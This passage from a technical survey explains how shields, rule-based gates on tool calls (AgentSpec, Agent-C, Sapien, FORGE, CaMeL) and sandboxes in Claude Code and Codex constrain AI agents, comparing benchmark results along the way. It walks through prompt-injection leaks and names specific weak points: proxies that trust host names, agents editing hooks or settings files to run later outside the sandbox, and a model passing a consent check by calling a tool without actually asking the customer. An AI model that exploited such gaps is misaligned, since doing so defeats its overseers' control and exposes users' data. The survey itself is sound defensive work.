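A simpler alternative to a shield, the *simplex architecture*, pairs the learned policy with a verified backup controller. The backup takes over whenever the next state would fall outside the region where the backup is known to be safe. Könighofer and colleagues note that this interferes more than a shield does, because the backup dictates one action, while a shield lets the agent choose any safe action.

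### The guarantee depends on the model

The main objection to shields is that their guarantees hold only if the model is accurate. If the road is icy but the model describes dry asphalt, the shield may let the vehicle stay at speed 3 when it is 7 cells from the wall. One step later, the vehicle is 4 cells away. If the brakes then fail to slow it, it will be 1 cell away, still at speed 3, and no action can prevent a crash.

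The shield may even stop working altogether if the environment does something the model rules out. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the agent's side then wins automatically, because the shield only has to be correct in environments that fit the model. Every action counts as safe from that point on, so the shield blocks nothing unless the designer adds a fallback, such as an emergency stop.

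Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method but argue that it is unavoidable. If the safety of an action depends on the situation, something has to specify when each action is safe. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, try to do without a model by having the designer list unsafe actions directly. They limit their analysis to environments without chance and do not require the list to cover every state, because the agent can learn to generalise from it. But a hard constraint then exists only for the listed actions. To list speeding up at 7 cells and speed 3, the designer would still have to work out the braking distance, a calculation that a model would have automated.

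The designer could answer this objection by making the model more conservative and assuming that the brakes may fail to slow the vehicle in any one step. At 7 cells away and speed 3, the shield would then block holding speed as well and allow only braking. If the brakes failed immediately, the vehicle would be 4 cells away at speed 3 and could still stop. This protects against only one failure, and on a dry road the agent has to brake earlier than necessary.

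Noisy sensors require similar caution. If the measured distance of 7 cells could really be 6, a strict shield has to assume 6 and again allows only braking. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) proposes using the noisy readings to shift the agent's choices towards actions more likely to be safe. This avoids blocking actions because of remote possibilities, but the agent can still take an unsafe action.

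A second reply is to update the model during operation. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes adaptive shields by Pranger and colleagues, which re-estimate the environment's probabilities from observations and periodically compute a new shield. This can correct a model whose errors show up before they cause harm, but it would not keep a vehicle from crashing if it first encounters ice 4 cells from the wall at speed 3.

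It is therefore safer to start with a cautious model and relax it through updates than to start with an optimistic one and repair it. Corsi and colleagues take the cautious approach with an exploring robot. Its shield treats all terrain beyond the range of its sensors as unsafe, so the robot moves only where it can remain within the area it has already observed. As the robot observes more, the shield allows it to go further. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe and always has a permitted action, provided the obstacles do not move and the model of the robot's motion is correct.

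## How are an agent's tool calls checked against written rules?

A shield needs a model of how its environment can develop, and nobody has one that covers everything that might follow from an email or a payment. Gates on tool calls therefore mostly don't predict what a call will lead to. They check each proposed call against written rules, using the call's arguments, the trace and sometimes a database. Rule languages differ mainly in how much of this information a rule can use.

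### The path of one transfer

Suppose the assistant again has a daily cap of 500 euros per payee and has already paid a supplier, Acme, 300 euros today. The user writes "Pay my Acme invoice". The assistant finds an invoice for 150 euros and proposes a transfer.

The gate has to intercept a call before it can check it, so developers usually wrap the function that the harness uses to run tools. Wang and colleagues did this for AgentSpec in LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. AgentSpec can intervene before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent signals that the task is finished. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, a monitor that wraps both the tool functions of several frameworks and two Python libraries for web requests. Without the library wrappers, code inside a tool could contact the payment service unchecked.

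The model's output is text, so a program then has to extract the tool's name and arguments, here a payee and an amount. A small mismatch can leave an argument unconstrained, as happened when a rule reported by Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Sapien* used the wrong argument name. Comparing the rule with the tool's list of arguments would have caught the mistake.

Next, the gate looks up the facts it needs to apply the rules, such as the 300 euros already paid, today's date and the user's identity. FORGE verifies the user's credentials in the enforcer rather than in the agent's own process, so the agent cannot falsely claim to act for someone else. FORGE also numbers the updates to its record, and each check waits until the record includes everything the proposed action depends on. To enforce a cap, the gate must finish with one transfer before it checks the next. Otherwise, if two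 transfers of 150 euros arrive together and the gate checks both against a total of 300, both pass and the total reaches 600.

Several rules may apply to the same call, so the gate needs a way to combine them. FORGE blocks a call if any rule denies it, and lets it through if at least one rule allows it and none denies it. The transfer would bring Acme's total to 450 euros, so the cap does not deny it, and another rule might allow transfers to approved payees. If no rule applies, FORGE applies a default, which determines what happens when a developer adds a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it.

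AgentSpec can respond to a violation by stopping the agent, asking the user, executing an action the developer chose in advance, or having the model reconsider. The last option leaves the next step to the model, so the constraint is hard only if the gate also checks the model's new proposal.

When Sapien blocks a tool call, its message to the agent identifies the argument that failed and includes the code of the condition. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving many applications, agents resolved 84% of blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo's shorter tasks, only 17 of 54 blocked calls were followed by an allowed one. Most of those blocks stopped the one action the task required, such as sending the email, so there was no alternative.

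Finally, the gate records the result, which brings Acme's total to 450 euros. Sapien checks and records calls in separate steps, and it records a call only after the tool has executed it.

### Four ways to write the rules

An AgentSpec rule names an event, one or more conditions, and a response:

```
rule @check_payee
trigger transfer
check !is_approved_payee
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the user has to confirm any transfer to a payee who is not approved. The rule is easy to read, but the approval check itself is in `is_approved_payee`, an ordinary Python function. Such a function receives the user's request and the agent's history, so it could also add up the day's transfers. AgentSpec can therefore express almost anything a programmer can compute, but someone who reads only the rule cannot tell whether the function is correct. In one of Wang and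 colleagues' examples, two functions search a program's text for requests to unapproved websites and for commands that output data. The researchers acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate.

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues introduced in 2025, treats rules as privileges for individual tools. A rule allows or denies a tool under conditions on its arguments, and a fallback determines what happens otherwise. In plain words, a rule for the assistant might be:

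```
allow transfer if payee is "Acme" and amount is at most 150
otherwise refuse
```

Nobody knows the amount, 150, until the assistant has read the invoice, so a rule written beforehand would have to allow any amount or guess a limit. According to Tiffany and colleagues, Progent deals with this by letting a language model revise the rules based on what the tools return. The revised rules fit the task better, but text from the invoice can then influence the model that writes them.

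Agent-C, from Kamath and colleagues, can relate calls to one another in time. The following rule requires the assistant to verify a payee before it makes a transfer to the same payee:

```
Before(transfer(payee=p1), True,
       verify_payee(payee=p2), p1 == p2)
```

`True` means the rule applies to every transfer. Other rules can require one call to follow another, or a condition to hold for every call to a tool. They can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to database records. In the simulated shop, for example, a customer's identity check counts only if it succeeded and the order belongs to that customer.

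Agent-C checks these rules while the model is still generating the call:

1. The model generates the tool's name and then its arguments in a fixed format. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes that argument and has the model generate it again.
2. Once the call is complete, Agent-C translates the trace, the call and the rules into a logical formula. A solver, a program that searches for ways to make a formula true, determines whether the trace could still continue without breaking a rule.
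3. If it could, the call goes to the tool. If not, Agent-C deletes the call and the model generates another.
4. After a fixed number of failures, the model receives an error message instead.

The second step is the good-prefix test from Ray's theorem. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities that this kind of generation needs, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. The guarantee is the same because no call reaches a tool before it passes the check, but the agent's task completion rate can differ. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 42.1% of the shop tasks with fine-grained deletion and 36.5% with prompting alone.

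Agent-C also accepts a rule that a confirmation must follow every payment, but it cannot make the confirmation happen. If the model tries to end the session without one, Agent-C marks the run as having ended in error. Its proof of compliance covers only runs that end normally.

Sapien reverses the approach by describing the sequences of calls that a task may involve and denying everything else. A rule for the invoice could be:

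```
list_invoices@inv . transfer(payee="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(on_acme_invoice))
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@inv` stores the list of invoices under the name `inv`. The function `on_acme_invoice` then compares the proposed amount with the stored list. The rule blocks any transfer that is made before the assistant has read the invoices, goes to anyone but Acme, or is for an amount that appears on no Acme invoice. It specifies how to determine the amount instead of stating a fixed one, so nobody has to rewrite the rule after the assistant reads the invoice.

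Sapien's language can also express choices, repetition and subtasks whose steps may be interleaved in any order. Suppose the user asks the assistant to forward Acme's invoice and answer a question from Bob, and the assistant searches the inbox twice. If either search could belong to either subtask, the enforcer tracks both possibilities until the assistant forwards or answers a particular email, then drops the one that no longer fits.

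A language model writes a new Sapien rule for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. An email the assistant reads later can supply data for a check but cannot change the check. However, nobody can write a precise rule for a request such as "Do the tasks on my to-do list" before seeing the list, so Sapien leaves a gap in the rule and has a model fill it once the assistant has fetched the list. If an attacker can edit the list, the completed rule will permit what the attacker added. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user chose to delegate those decisions to the list, and that the alternative is to permit any action after fetching it.

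The daily cap, which a simple automaton can enforce, is awkward to express in most of these languages. In AgentSpec, it is a Python function. Progent's rules check one call at a time, so they can limit each transfer but not the daily total. Agent-C's language can't add up amounts over a trace, so the rule would have to query a database that keeps the total. A Sapien rule can store a list of earlier transfers, but it covers only one task, and the user may make several requests in a day. FORGE's language has no built-in support for time, so a developer has to handle the dates separately. A company using one of these systems may still want a small separate gate for the cap.

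### A leak that no single call reveals

Some leaks consist entirely of calls that look harmless. Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's proposal and email the summary. The proposal contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address, and the assistant follows it. FORGE records each step along with the earlier steps that may have influenced it:

| Step | Event | May depend on | Untrusted source involved? | Confidential source involved? |
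|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a summary | – | No | No |
| 2 | The assistant opens the proposal | 1 | No | No |
| 3 | The file system returns the proposal | 1–2 | Yes | No |
| 4 | The assistant opens the company's price list | 1–3 | Yes | No |
| 5 | The file system returns the price list | 1–4 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | The assistant proposes an email to an outside address | 1–5 | Yes | Yes |

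When a rule checks calls one by one, there is no good reason for it to block any of these. The assistant is supposed to read proposals and price lists, and it writes to people outside the company every day. A check of the email's text might detect the prices, but only if somebody has specified what confidential prices look like.

A data-flow rule depends on where the information came from:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
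```

This rule denies an action *a* if it sends something outside, an untrusted source may have influenced it, and it may carry confidential data. It is written in Datalog, a database query language that is useful here because it supports recursive definitions. An event counts as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, through any number of intermediate steps. Datalog programs of the kind FORGE uses also always finish with a definite answer, and a tool can check them for contradictory or redundant rules before deployment. But FORGE lets rules call outside functions, including classifiers, and the answer is then only as reliable as those functions.

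A rule on single calls could also stop this leak, but it would have to be much stricter. FORGE's developers tested a classic military scheme in which an agent may read only files at or below its own clearance and write only to people with at least that clearance. Under this scheme, an agent cleared for the most secret files could never write to an outside supplier, even to say thank you. The data-flow rule lets the agent write to the supplier until it has read both an untrusted document and a confidential one.

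After that, however, the rule blocks every outside email, including the thank-you note. FORGE cannot observe which parts of its input a model used, so it assumes that each new message depends on all the messages in that input. It links too much rather than too little because an unnecessary link can only cause a false block, while a missing link can let a violation through. The rule deliberately allows the assistant to send the price list to the wrong customer by mistake if no untrusted text was involved. Tiffany and colleagues make the same criticism of data-flow systems in general, saying that they approve any action that untrusted data has not influenced. They add that people have to label the data sources by hand.

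### Following data across several agents

If one agent reads the mail and another makes payments, the paying agent may never open the supplier's invoice. A gate that checked only the paying agent's history would then find no untrusted source. FORGE links each message between agents to the events that led to it. This connects the proposed transfer to the invoice through the mail-reading agent's message, so the same recursive rule applies.

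The record is a graph rather than a list because agents may work at the same time, so an earlier event in the log did not necessarily influence a later one. If a third agent reads an unrelated web page just before the transfer, the two events would appear connected in a list. The graph connects them only if that agent's output reached the paying agent.

The same links can show whether an approval applies. FORGE's developers tested this on MALADE, a system in which several agents consult a US database of drug labels to determine whether a type of drug is associated with a health problem. An agent needed a supervisor's approval from its current session, not an earlier one. Without FORGE, agents based on GPT-4.1 made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, because each blocked agent asked for approval and tried again. The system answered correctly in all 15 trials either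 way.

Like any reference monitor, FORGE has to intercept every relevant action, but its guarantee also requires an accurate graph. If a wrapped function starts several tasks at once, FORGE may decide before all their messages have entered the graph. The graph also has to include information that passes through shared memory. In OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can serve several people, all conversations draw on the same stored facts, so something one person confided could come up in a conversation with another.

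### Separating the plan from untrusted content

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, prevents untrusted text from influencing which steps the agent takes. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", it works roughly as follows:

1. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. The program finds the latest invoice from Acme, extracts the amount and transfers it to Acme.
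2. An interpreter, an ordinary piece of software, runs the program. To extract the amount, it passes the invoice to a second model that has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may receive it. Before each tool call, it compares these labels with the rules.

A planted instruction in the invoice can still make the second model return a wrong amount, but it cannot add a step that emails the price list, because the program is already written and the model that reads the invoice cannot call tools. The labels also restrict who can receive the data. If the user asks for an email whose contents happen to come from the price list, the text's label permits only employees to receive it, and the interpreter refuses to send it to anyone else.

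Labelling individual values can be more precise than FORGE's treatment of a conversation, because a label applies to one value rather than to everything the model has read. In the leak above, a thank-you note that contains nothing from the price list would not inherit the list's restrictions. However, CaMeL is less flexible. Tiffany and colleagues object that its plan fixes the order of steps in advance and supports only tasks that the user states in a single message. This makes it difficult to plan for a to-do list that the agent has yet to read. A Sapien rule permits many routes to the same goal, and the agent chooses among them as it goes. CaMeL also requires developers to build the agent around it, whereas FORGE can be added to an existing agent.

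FORGE aims for some of the same precision without changing the agent. Its rules check whether the user asked for an action and whether the action's target comes from an acceptable source. Such a rule can allow a transfer to Acme even after the agent has read a suspicious email, as long as the email did not supply the payee.

### How the systems performed

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, using rules they had written from descriptions of the risks being tested. An agent controlling a household robot had completed up to 79% of hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard, but completed none with AgentSpec. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. As with the hand-written driving rules, these results provide little evidence about hazards that the rules were not written for.

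Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of unsafe programs from an agent that writes and runs code. Their counts for 25 types of risk total 422 programs, of which AgentSpec flagged 333, or 79%. The share is 91% if we exclude two categories in which the agent's programs turned out not to contain the intended flaw. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. In the category of programs that could leak information through side channels, AgentSpec flagged only 3 of 25.

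AgentSpec is the only one of these systems for which this report includes another group's results, and that group, Kamath and colleagues, was presenting a competing system, Agent-C. They wrote the rules of a simulated shop and airline in both systems' languages. They tested the systems on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and counted a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules. With AgentSpec and the open model Qwen3-32B, the agent still broke rules in 16% of shop tasks and 21% of airline tasks. However, it completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%).

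The table compares results with and without each gate. The figures for Agent-C, Sapien and FORGE come from their own developers, and "violations" means something different in each group of rows. On τ-bench it is the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule. For Sapien it is the share of attacks the rules would not prevent, and for FORGE it is the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Gate and benchmark | Model | Violations, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
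|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, τ-bench shop | Qwen3-32B | 62% → 16% | 26% → 37% |
| Agent-C, τ-bench shop | Qwen3-32B | 62% → 0% | 26% → 53% |
| Agent-C, τ-bench shop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% → 0% | 77% → 80% |
| Agent-C, τ-bench airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% → 0% | 42% → 44% |
| Agent-C, τ-bench airline | GPT-5 | 29% → 0% | 38% → 43% |
| Sapien, AgentDojo | Four Gemini and Claude models | 100% → 5–7% | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 tasks |
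| Sapien, Toolathlon | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% → 35% | Within 4% of the original rate |
| FORGE, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 84% → 63% |

Progent and CaMeL are missing because neither Tiffany and colleagues nor FORGE's developers tested them. Their criticisms are of the two systems' designs, and their experiments do not show which approach works better.

### What perfect compliance means

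Agent-C's violation rate of zero follows from its design. Kamath and colleagues proved that Agent-C lets a call reach a tool only if the trace still complies with the rules. The zero rate therefore does not show whether those rules match the shop's written policy.

The refund rule may not match the policy, which accepts only an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues call their version a faithful translation, but for gift cards the printed rule checks only whether the name of the payment method contains "gift_card", not whether the card exists or belongs to the customer. The refund tool may well check this itself. If it does not, a refund to somebody else's gift card would count as perfect compliance.

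The rule on customers' consent has a similar weakness. The shop requires the agent to get explicit confirmation before certain actions, but a program cannot easily tell whether a customer has agreed. Kamath and colleagues therefore gave the agent an extra tool that records the customer's approval, and the gate can check that the agent has called it. A model could pass this check by calling the tool without asking the customer.

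The results still have value. Agent-C prevented all the harm in 34 tasks in which a simulated customer tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Without a gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of such tasks in the shop. The gate also raised the number of completed tasks in every Agent-C row of the table, probably because a blocked agent often finds the correct next step.

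FORGE's developers found the same effect on τ²-bench with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average success in the airline simulation rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, though Gemini's fell slightly. Almost all of the gain came from the 33 of 150 task-model combinations in which FORGE blocked at least one action. In the shop simulation, where the agents already did well, success rose by about one percentage point.

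### Attacks that the rules leave open

FORGE's developers used AgentDojo to compare their data-flow rules with the stricter rules of FIDES, another system, which forbid consequential actions once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. Both sets of rules kept successful attacks below 1%, but the agent completed only 33% of ordinary tasks under the FIDES rules, compared with 63% under FORGE's and 84% with no gate. A simpler defence, in which a model chose the permitted tools for each task, let 3.1% of attacks succeed and let the agent complete 73% of ordinary tasks. Whether FORGE's additional protection justifies the drop in completed tasks depends on what a successful attack could do.

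Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then asking whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every language model used as a judge inside a rule would give the answer the attacker wanted. The attack success rate without a gate is therefore 100%. This test is more demanding than an ordinary one, which plants an injection and measures how often the agent follows it. In an ordinary test, a model that resists injections makes the gate look better.

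On AgentDojo, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks, compared with 83–87% for a list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, where the attacks misused tools that the task required, Sapien ruled out 65% of 212 attacks, twice as many as the list. Tiffany and colleagues wrote the Toolathlon attack goals themselves because the benchmark has none.

Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of the text the agent wrote. For example, an agent might be asked to summarize job interviews while an attacker wants the summary to recommend a rejected candidate. A rule can specify the file's name and the tool that writes it, but no exact condition can establish that the summary is honest. Other attacks needed no tool. One AgentDojo goal only requires the agent to include a certain sentence in its reply, and it accounted for 36% of the attacks that Sapien could not rule out on that benchmark. FORGE's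 remaining failures on AgentDojo also concerned the final reply, which its developers had not placed behind the gate.

Sapien's rules also sometimes blocked legitimate work, because the model that wrote them had not seen the data. In one case, a rule required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Vague requests make the rules too permissive. If the user asks for a reply to Bob and the inbox has emails from two people called Bob, the rule permits a reply to either.

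For the Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues also had to remove a tool that runs arbitrary Python code, which made a few tasks harder. A rule can constrain both the payee and the amount of a transfer because the transfer tool takes them as separate arguments. But a tool that runs code takes only the program's text as its argument, and a condition on that text cannot reliably establish which files the program will change or which servers it will contact.

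## How do sandboxes, allowlists and permissions limit what an agent can reach?

A coding agent does most of its work by running commands. A sandbox is an execution environment in which the operating system, a virtual machine or a proxy restricts the files, network and processes a program can reach. It limits the effects of commands instead of checking their text. To set one up, a developer has to know which folders and servers the agent needs, but does not have to predict what each program will do.

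### Checking a command and limiting its effects

Suppose an agent repairing an online shop's website proposes the command `npm test`. npm is a tool for managing JavaScript projects, and this command runs whatever program the project's settings specify as its test. A gate that checks only this harmless-looking command cannot distinguish a program that tests a price calculation from one that deletes the user's photographs. The agent may also have rewritten the program a minute earlier. The gate could inspect the program too, but the program may load more code from elsewhere while it runs.

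The operating system can limit the program without analysing it, because an ordinary program cannot change a file or contact a server directly. It has to send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The request concerns a particular file or address, and the kernel can look up which process sent it. If the agent's commands may write only to the shop's folder, the kernel blocks any request to delete a photograph outside it, whatever command led to the request.

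The test program may also start a second program, which starts a third, but a gate on commands checks only the first program. The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, every process that a command starts inherits the same limits, so the limits apply no matter how many programs run between the agent and the one that opens a file.

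The kernel cannot distinguish a repair from sabotage inside the shop's folder. Also, a gate refuses a whole call, but the kernel refuses individual operations, so if it blocks a command halfway through, the command's earlier changes remain.

### File limits and network limits

Programs need to read many files from all over the machine, such as shared libraries and settings, but they write to only a few places. Most file limits therefore allow writes only to a short list of folders and restrict reads much less.

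Limiting the network takes an extra component. Developers want to allow hosts by name, while the kernel handles connections by numerical address, and the addresses behind a name can change. Claude Code's sandbox therefore closes every direct route to the internet and leaves only a connection to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic. When the agent tries to install a package, the connection goes through three steps:

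1. The installer asks the proxy to connect it to a host, which it identifies by name.
2. The proxy looks for the name on an allowlist.
3. If the name is there, the proxy forwards the traffic. If not, it refuses the connection or asks the user, depending on the settings.

A program that ignores the proxy has no other way out.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file limits and network limits are effective only together. Without a network limit, an agent controlled by an injected instruction could read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and send them to the attacker. Without a file limit, the agent could change a file that will later be run by a program outside the sandbox with full network access.

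### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

Even with both limits, a secret inside the sandbox is at risk if the allowlist includes a host that accepts uploads. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default read most of the machine, including the files that hold SSH keys and cloud passwords. They also inherit Claude Code's environment variables, where developers often keep access tokens. Users can block this access, but they have to know the secrets are there.

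A safer design keeps the real credential out of the sandbox. Anthropic does this in the version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers, where the agent often has to send code to a GitHub repository. Inside the sandbox, the version-control program Git has only a limited credential for a proxy. The proxy checks this credential and the request, for example to make sure that the request changes only the branch the user configured. It then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes a more general version, which adds credentials to requests at the network layer so that the agent can use private services without holding the credentials itself.

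This prevents theft of the credential, but the agent can still misuse its access. It could push harmful code to the permitted branch, and the proxy would attach the real token to that request too.

### The default limits in Codex

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (18 November 2026) explains how OpenAI chose the limits for its coding agent. Users select a permission profile, a named set of file and network restrictions. OpenAI designed the default profile, `:workspace`, to be cautious while still letting the agent do useful work. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists two other built-in profiles, a read-only profile and `:danger-full-access`, which removes the restrictions.

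Under the default profile, commands can write to the workspace, usually the folder with the project's code, so the agent does not have to ask before each edit. Some folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including `.codex`, which holds settings for Codex, and `.git`, which can contain hooks. Hooks are small programs that Git runs automatically at certain moments. If the agent could change a hook, the changed code might later run outside the sandbox.

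By default, commands can read any file that the user could read. OpenAI considered it impractical to limit reads to the workspace because compilers and other tools need libraries and settings stored elsewhere, and many ordinary tasks would fail without them. It acknowledges that this broad access exposes sensitive files, such as settings that contain access keys. Users can block reads of particular files or of all files whose names match a pattern.

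Commands have no network access, so a command that reads an access key cannot upload it directly. This makes the broad reading rights less dangerous. But the agent cannot download a software library the project needs unless the user grants further access, and each grant weakens the protection for everything the agent can read.

OpenAI says an agent can still take harmful actions under these limits. It gives the example of an agent adding malicious code to a software package installed in the workspace. The user's editor might later run that package outside the sandbox, and the user might not notice the change because Git often ignores installed packages. The file limit controls which files the agent can write, but not what other programs do with those files. OpenAI relies on training to make the model less likely to misuse the access that remains.

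Codex at first had no sandbox on Windows. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that users in September 2025 had to either approve nearly every command, including reads, or let the agent run everything without restrictions. InfoQ (2026) describes the two designs that followed. In the first, OpenAI created an artificial identity that could write only in chosen folders, and Codex ran commands with that identity's write permissions. The second runs commands under separate Windows accounts, including one for offline work and one for online work. Firewall rules can then limit an account's network access, whichever program is running under it.

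When OpenAI's own employees use Codex, a network rule lets it connect to expected hosts, blocks certain others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also runs persistent agents like OpenClaw, for which it combines the Codex sandbox with automatic review, agent identities, monitoring, and trusted services that manage the agents.

### Permission rules and the sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code restricts the agent with permission rules and a sandbox. Permission rules determine whether a tool call runs, is refused or needs the user's approval. The sandbox limits what shell commands can reach when they run. It is off by default, and on Windows it works only inside WSL2, a Linux environment for Windows.

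With the sandbox switched on, its default limits resemble those of Codex:

| | Codex, `:workspace` profile | Claude Code, sandbox on |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The workspace and temporary folders, except protected folders | The working folder, a temporary folder and folders the user has added, except protected paths |
| Reading | Everything the user can read | Most of the machine, including credential files |
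| Network | None | Only through the proxy, with an allowlist that starts empty |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow the permission rules instead. The file-reading tool can therefore open a folder that a user has blocked only in the sandbox's settings, and the network allowlist does not limit the tool that fetches web pages. Li and colleagues found gaps of this kind in their tests of coding agents. In the May 2026 version of Claude Code, a user could block the folder for both the file-reading tool and shell commands with a permission rule, because the sandbox also adopted those rules. Hooks also run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, as do local MCP servers, which are separate programs that give the agent extra tools.

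The sandbox lets Claude Code ask for permission less often. As Anthropic described the product in 2025, Claude Code without the sandbox asked before changing anything or running commands, except for a few safe ones, and users who click "approve" all day may stop reading what they approve. In auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs commands inside the sandbox without asking. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but does not say how many people or tasks this covers. The figure measures how often users were interrupted, not whether the sandbox stops more harm than the prompts did.

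Auto-allow mode can weaken other rules in ways a user might not expect. In the May 2026 version, a command could change a file in the working folder without approval even when the editing tool needed approval for the same change. Rules requiring the agent to ask before running a command had no effect if the command could run inside the sandbox. Rules that forbade a command still applied, and the agent still had to ask before deleting critical folders.

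Anthropic also listed several limitations of the sandbox in May 2026. The proxy approves a connection based on the host name that the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, so a program might reach a host that is not on the allowlist. Organisations that need a stronger guarantee can install their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic. If a user allows writes to a folder of programs or to command-line configuration files, the agent can plant code that later runs with greater privileges. A special mode for running inside a container also weakens the sandbox considerably.

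Some commands also run outside the sandbox by design. Users can exempt a tool that does not work inside it. When the sandbox makes a command fail, the model can propose rerunning it outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission rules. An administrator can switch this option off.

In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic wrote that a compromised Claude Code could not steal a user's SSH keys. That is true only under certain settings. By default, commands can read the keys, and the empty allowlist keeps them from sending the keys anywhere. Anthropic's later comparison, *Choose a sandbox environment*, is more careful and warns that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read. It advises users to check a sandbox's limitations before relying on it as a hard control.

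### Containers and virtual machines

Seatbelt and bubblewrap restrict programs on the user's own system. A container gives the agent a separate file system with its own tools and settings, and the user decides which folders to share with it. But the container still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer. Anthropic considers this the strongest form of separation. The table uses Anthropic's estimates of how much effort each one takes to set up.

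| Approach | What it covers | Setup effort | Work it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system limits on commands | Shell commands and the processes they start | Minimal to low | Some tools, such as Docker, do not run inside |
| Operating-system limits on the whole agent | Also file tools, hooks and MCP servers | Low | The user must also allow the files and hosts that the agent itself needs |
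| Container | The development environment | Medium to high | The user has to recreate the environment, and tools on the host are out of reach |
| Virtual machine | A full operating system | High | The same, with a second operating system to maintain |

OpenAI chose operating-system limits for Codex because separate environments disrupt some work. Many developers have adapted their laptops over years, and OpenAI points out that reproducing that setup in a container takes effort. Some tasks also depend on tools that run only on the host.

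*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that work with the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Willison wanted stronger isolation without moving the whole agent, so each prototype runs only the agent's commands in a separate Linux environment, which can reach only the folders and hosts the user allows. One uses WebAssembly, a format for running code in isolation, another uses Apple's containers, and the third uses the virtual-machine software QEMU. All three implement the same protocols, so a user can change the type of isolation without changing the agent. Willison also wanted to make smaller, less capable models safer to run.

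Stronger isolation does not protect anything the user places inside the sandbox. If a virtual machine shares the user's project folder and has open network access, the agent can still ruin the project or publish it, even though the machine's separate kernel protects the rest of the laptop. The choice of shared folders and permitted hosts therefore matters at least as much as the choice between a container and a virtual machine.

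For agents that work unattended, Anthropic advises against relying only on limits on shell commands, because those limits don't cover file tools or MCP servers. It says an agent running without permission prompts should always be inside a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox around the whole process. It is less strict about auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the user reviews actions, but still recommends isolation as an extra layer.

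### Who may change the rules?

Most permission systems have three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets an action through, a deny rule refuses it, and an ask rule pauses it until someone approves. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes network rules for Codex in which a deny rule always takes precedence, as it does in FORGE. A company can therefore write one rule that allows all of a partner's hosts and another that blocks one of them.

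Small differences in notation also change which hosts an agent can reach. In Codex, `*.example.com` covers `api.example.com` but not `example.com`, while `**.example.com` covers both. A `*` on its own allows every public host that no rule denies.

Claude Code combines the lists of writable folders set by the organisation, the user and the project, so a user can add folders that the organisation did not list. For readable folders and network hosts, administrators can specify that only their own allow entries count. At OpenAI, administrators let employees choose between a read-only mode and a mode for writing in the workspace, but not a mode without a sandbox. Anthropic calls a shared container setup a convention, because Claude Code also runs outside the container unless the organisation prevents this by other means.

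An agent must not be able to change the rules that limit it. This is Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. A coding agent can easily violate it because its settings are ordinary text files, often in the folder where it works. Anthropic warns that if a sandboxed session can write to these files, it can add hooks, permission rules or MCP servers that run without a sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code. This can happen even if the sandbox works correctly throughout the first session.

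Anthropic's tool for sandboxing the whole agent therefore blocks writes to the riskiest settings in the project, whatever the user has allowed. On macOS, the tool checks each write as it happens, so it also protects projects that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, it compiles the list of protected files when it starts, so it does not protect projects created later. Anthropic advises Linux users to review everything that an unattended session created. It also recommends installing the tool outside every folder the agent can write to.

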